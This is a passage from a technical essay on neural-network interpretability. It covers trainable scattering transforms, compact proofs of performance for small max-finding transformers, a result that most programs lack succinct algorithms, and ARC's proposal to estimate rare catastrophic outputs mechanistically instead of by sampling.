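Staying close to the algorithm lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on SuroTex, whose images are most like classical textures, and by about seven on MINC-2500, whose images are least like them. Another trainable version of the scattering transform did better still on MINC-2500, at 69.6 per cent. The known starting point helped most when data were scarce. With 0.5 per cent of the EuroSAT training images, the network reached 45.4 per cent from a random start, 62.8 per cent from the known start with the strong penalty, and 64.8 per cent from the known start without it. The advantage therefore came from the starting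 point and not from the restriction.

With the strong penalty, the filters' sizes and orientations hardly changed, while the filters of the randomly started network failed a basic test for being wavelets. Researchers can compare each trained filter in the penalized network with the one it started as, which gives that network a specific interpretation that few ordinary networks have.

But small changes to the weights can still have large effects. On MINC-2500, the network with the strong penalty scored more than nine percentage points higher than the fixed algorithm. That gain comes from what training added to the solution, so the scattering transform alone doesn't explain it.

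## Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Zhang and colleagues' proof concerned performance on new images, but a proof can also test an explanation of a finished network. If the explanation is correct, it should let someone prove that the network works without having to try every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that return the largest of four numbers.

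### How the networks work

The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no MLP blocks. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts, and the networks got 99.92 per cent of inputs right on average.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, the head gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. If 38 replaces 40, the share for 41 rises to about 98 per cent. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed the same when the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but the largest of four random numbers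 is almost never that small.

### Long and short proofs

Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that a certain program never returns more than a network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running that program on one network's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

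| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right on 12, 12, 41, 7 and on 30, 30, 41, 7, along with a few similar inputs, it must also be right on 12, 30, 41, 7, because mixing 12 and 30 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of those other inputs does. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

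Attention falls steadily as numbers get smaller, so the shortest proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for them, instead of checking the third number case by case. It has to count an input as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, that rule alone counts about 6.9 per cent of inputs as wrong.

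They wrote 102 such proof strategies, and the shorter ones generally used more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity. Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the rival accounts of permutation networks, and Yip and colleagues used their numerical-integration account to bound errors in modular addition.

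The advantage over checking every input grows quickly as the list gets longer. With 20 numbers instead of four, an exhaustive check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Their proof based on separate paths took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average. But the task is still very simple, and the researchers concede that they learned nothing substantially new about the networks from the proofs. They also couldn't find a way to verify the copying step without a lot of computation. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the weights carry out that step.

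### Ten harmless errors

A proof has to assume that the unexplained part of a network takes the worst possible values, whereas an ablation can replace them with averages. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 1, and ten components that nobody understands each add an error between −0.15 and 0.15. Six of these errors together couldn't change the answer, but all ten could reduce the lead by 1.5, so the proof has to count the network's answer as wrong. If every input is like this one, the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

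But if the errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, they would overturn the answer on only about one input in 22,000, so the network would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The proof can't use this estimate unless it also shows that the errors don't add up in the same direction.

Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. They separated the main patterns in each matrix from a remainder that looked like random noise. In their main network, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. This is small, because on the same scale raising a number by one raises its score by about 7. But calculating the full product is one of the steps that a shorter proof has to avoid, and the cheaper methods gave much larger limits:

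| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders in full | 1.85 |
| Best method without the full product | 5.67 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound the matrices one after another | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

A change of 97 could cancel the attention advantage of a number 13 higher than its rival, and a change of 2,732 could outweigh even the difference between 63 and 0. These limits are loose because each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the direction one matrix stretches most is usually not the one the next matrix stretches most. Bounding the matrices separately requires assuming that those directions coincide. Handling the attention remainder with less computation lowered the average guarantee from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent.

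This creates a difficulty for the ideal-algorithm view, under which the residual should have no pattern. A patternless residual allows a simple description of the network, but it makes a short proof harder to find, because a pattern could explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation of the cancelling exists. Calling a residual noise therefore implies that its parts don't reinforce one another, which needs its own evidence.

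The claim was not quite true of this network. The entries in the four remainders were distributed almost like random numbers. But when the researchers replaced them with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest change averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the actual value. The errors were concentrated among the larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that training did less to remove errors there because, when the largest number is high, the next one is usually further below it.

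### Most programs have no short algorithm

Proof length measures the work of checking an explanation, while description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to write it down. One of these networks has 8,320 weights, or about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each, but "attend to larger numbers and copy them" takes only seven words. The short description leaves out exceptions, such as the unreliable copying of small numbers, and adding each one makes it longer.

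Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks how often a program has a short description of this kind. He defines an algorithm as a flow chart whose arrows are labelled with operations, and a program implements it by supplying code for each arrow. An algorithm for a program of size n is succinct if its size is at most f(n), where f grows more slowly than n. If f is the square root, for example, a succinct algorithm for a program of a million symbols has at most a thousand. Seiller shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get larger.

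There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, but only 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer. If each short string describes one program, almost all 100-bit programs have no description that short.

The count works only if a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into one program. Under Seiller's basic definition, many programs can implement the same flow chart, and a chart with a single arrow labelled "compute the answer" would fit every program. The code that fills in the arrow would then contain everything worth explaining. Unrestricted mappings caused the same problem for causal abstraction, and the remedy is again to include the translation in the count.

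Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm. We can infer little from this about any particular trained network, because training selects very unusual settings. For example, one short formula describes most of what the network that adds modulo 113 computes. But being unusual doesn't guarantee that a trained network has a succinct algorithm, and Seiller leaves open whether trained networks do.

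A network can also be compressible without having a succinct algorithm. Training code and a starting number for its random-number generator can reproduce the weights, including the remainders that look like noise. But this code, like Lillicrap and Kording's hundred lines, doesn't describe the steps that the trained network follows.

### Explanations that only a machine can use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that funded Gross and colleagues' work, no longer requires that people be able to read an explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

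ARC wants such estimates in order to find rare disasters. Suppose a detector marks an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling the combined event would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The separate estimates are rough, because a million runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. Assuming that the conditions are independent could cause a much larger error. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

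ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For a chosen tolerance ε, the estimator may take roughly as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance of the output.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as 10,000 random samples typically are. An explanation could meet this requirement trivially by stating the average, so ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network and averages the error over them.

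The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define formally. Roughly, it has to deduce the average from the network's structure instead of assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has tried. For example, a network might have 100 binary inputs, ignore 90 of them, and give arbitrary answers for the 1,024 combinations of the other ten. The explanation has to identify the ten inputs that matter, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 cases to get the exact average. ARC treats a network that has memorised arbitrary answers in this way, with the explanation describing whatever structure there is and the estimator computing the rest.

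### Estimates for random networks

The latest results are about untrained networks. If a hidden unit's input follows a standard normal distribution and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. This calculation doesn't require running the unit, while an average of 100 random runs is typically off by about 0.06. In deeper layers, the units' inputs are no longer exactly normal, and they depend on one another. ARC's method therefore passes summary statistics from layer to layer, including means, variances and measures of how several units vary together.

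The complete list would soon become too long. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general strategy of alternately performing one step of a calculation exactly and simplifying the result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that this approach is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights, both in theory and in experiments. However, random weights contain no learned solution to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about the paper, compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and predicts that extending the approach to trained networks will be much harder.

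ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The method for random networks keeps the simpler statistics and drops those that involve many units at once. Training could make the dropped statistics the most important, so dropping them may not work for trained networks. Networks that reuse their weights at every step are another obstacle, because complicated structure can arise in them even when the weights are random.

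The calculation itself can also go wrong. According to a comment on *ARC progress update matching sampling*, many of the sums involved never converge, which is a problem for very precise estimates. Henry (2026) proposes a correction for networks with 32 layers in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, an AI-assisted entry in a competition based on ARC's work, so depth seems to cause problems in practice too.

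Importance sampling, which deliberately tries the inputs most likely to cause an event, can be harder to beat than plain sampling. In earlier experiments on rare events, it did better than methods that used a network's internals, which beat plain sampling, according to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*.

Estimates also lack the main advantage of a compact proof, whose guarantee may be weak but is always true. ARC's estimator may rely on an explanation it can't check. ARC considers this acceptable if a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, in about the time training takes, because the accuracy requirement then covers both algorithms. But that requirement applies to the average over training runs, so the estimate for a particular network could still be badly wrong.

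### Whether this counts as understanding

Seiller's work contains an objection to the whole approach. A complete list of a network's matrices can formally count as an algorithm, but he argues that it isn't informative, because an algorithm should also be something people can grasp and communicate. An unreadable explanation as large as the network fails that test, because nobody would learn from it how the network works, even if every estimate based on it were correct.

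ARC accepts that people won't understand the explanation and says they don't need to. It thinks most networks contain structure too complicated for people to understand fully, so the realistic options are a partial explanation for people or a complete one for an algorithm. According to the summary of Hilton's talk, the matching sampling principle could also provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value. Such a definition could at least be tested by comparing an estimate with the results of sampling when the event is common enough.

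The reply is convincing for questions that someone can state in advance, such as how often a detector will report a catastrophe, but weaker when the difficulty is knowing what to ask. An estimator might calculate how often Claude misses a line break after the characters "@@", but only for someone who already suspected that those characters mattered. Gurnee and colleagues suspected this because they could see what the counting heads attended to.
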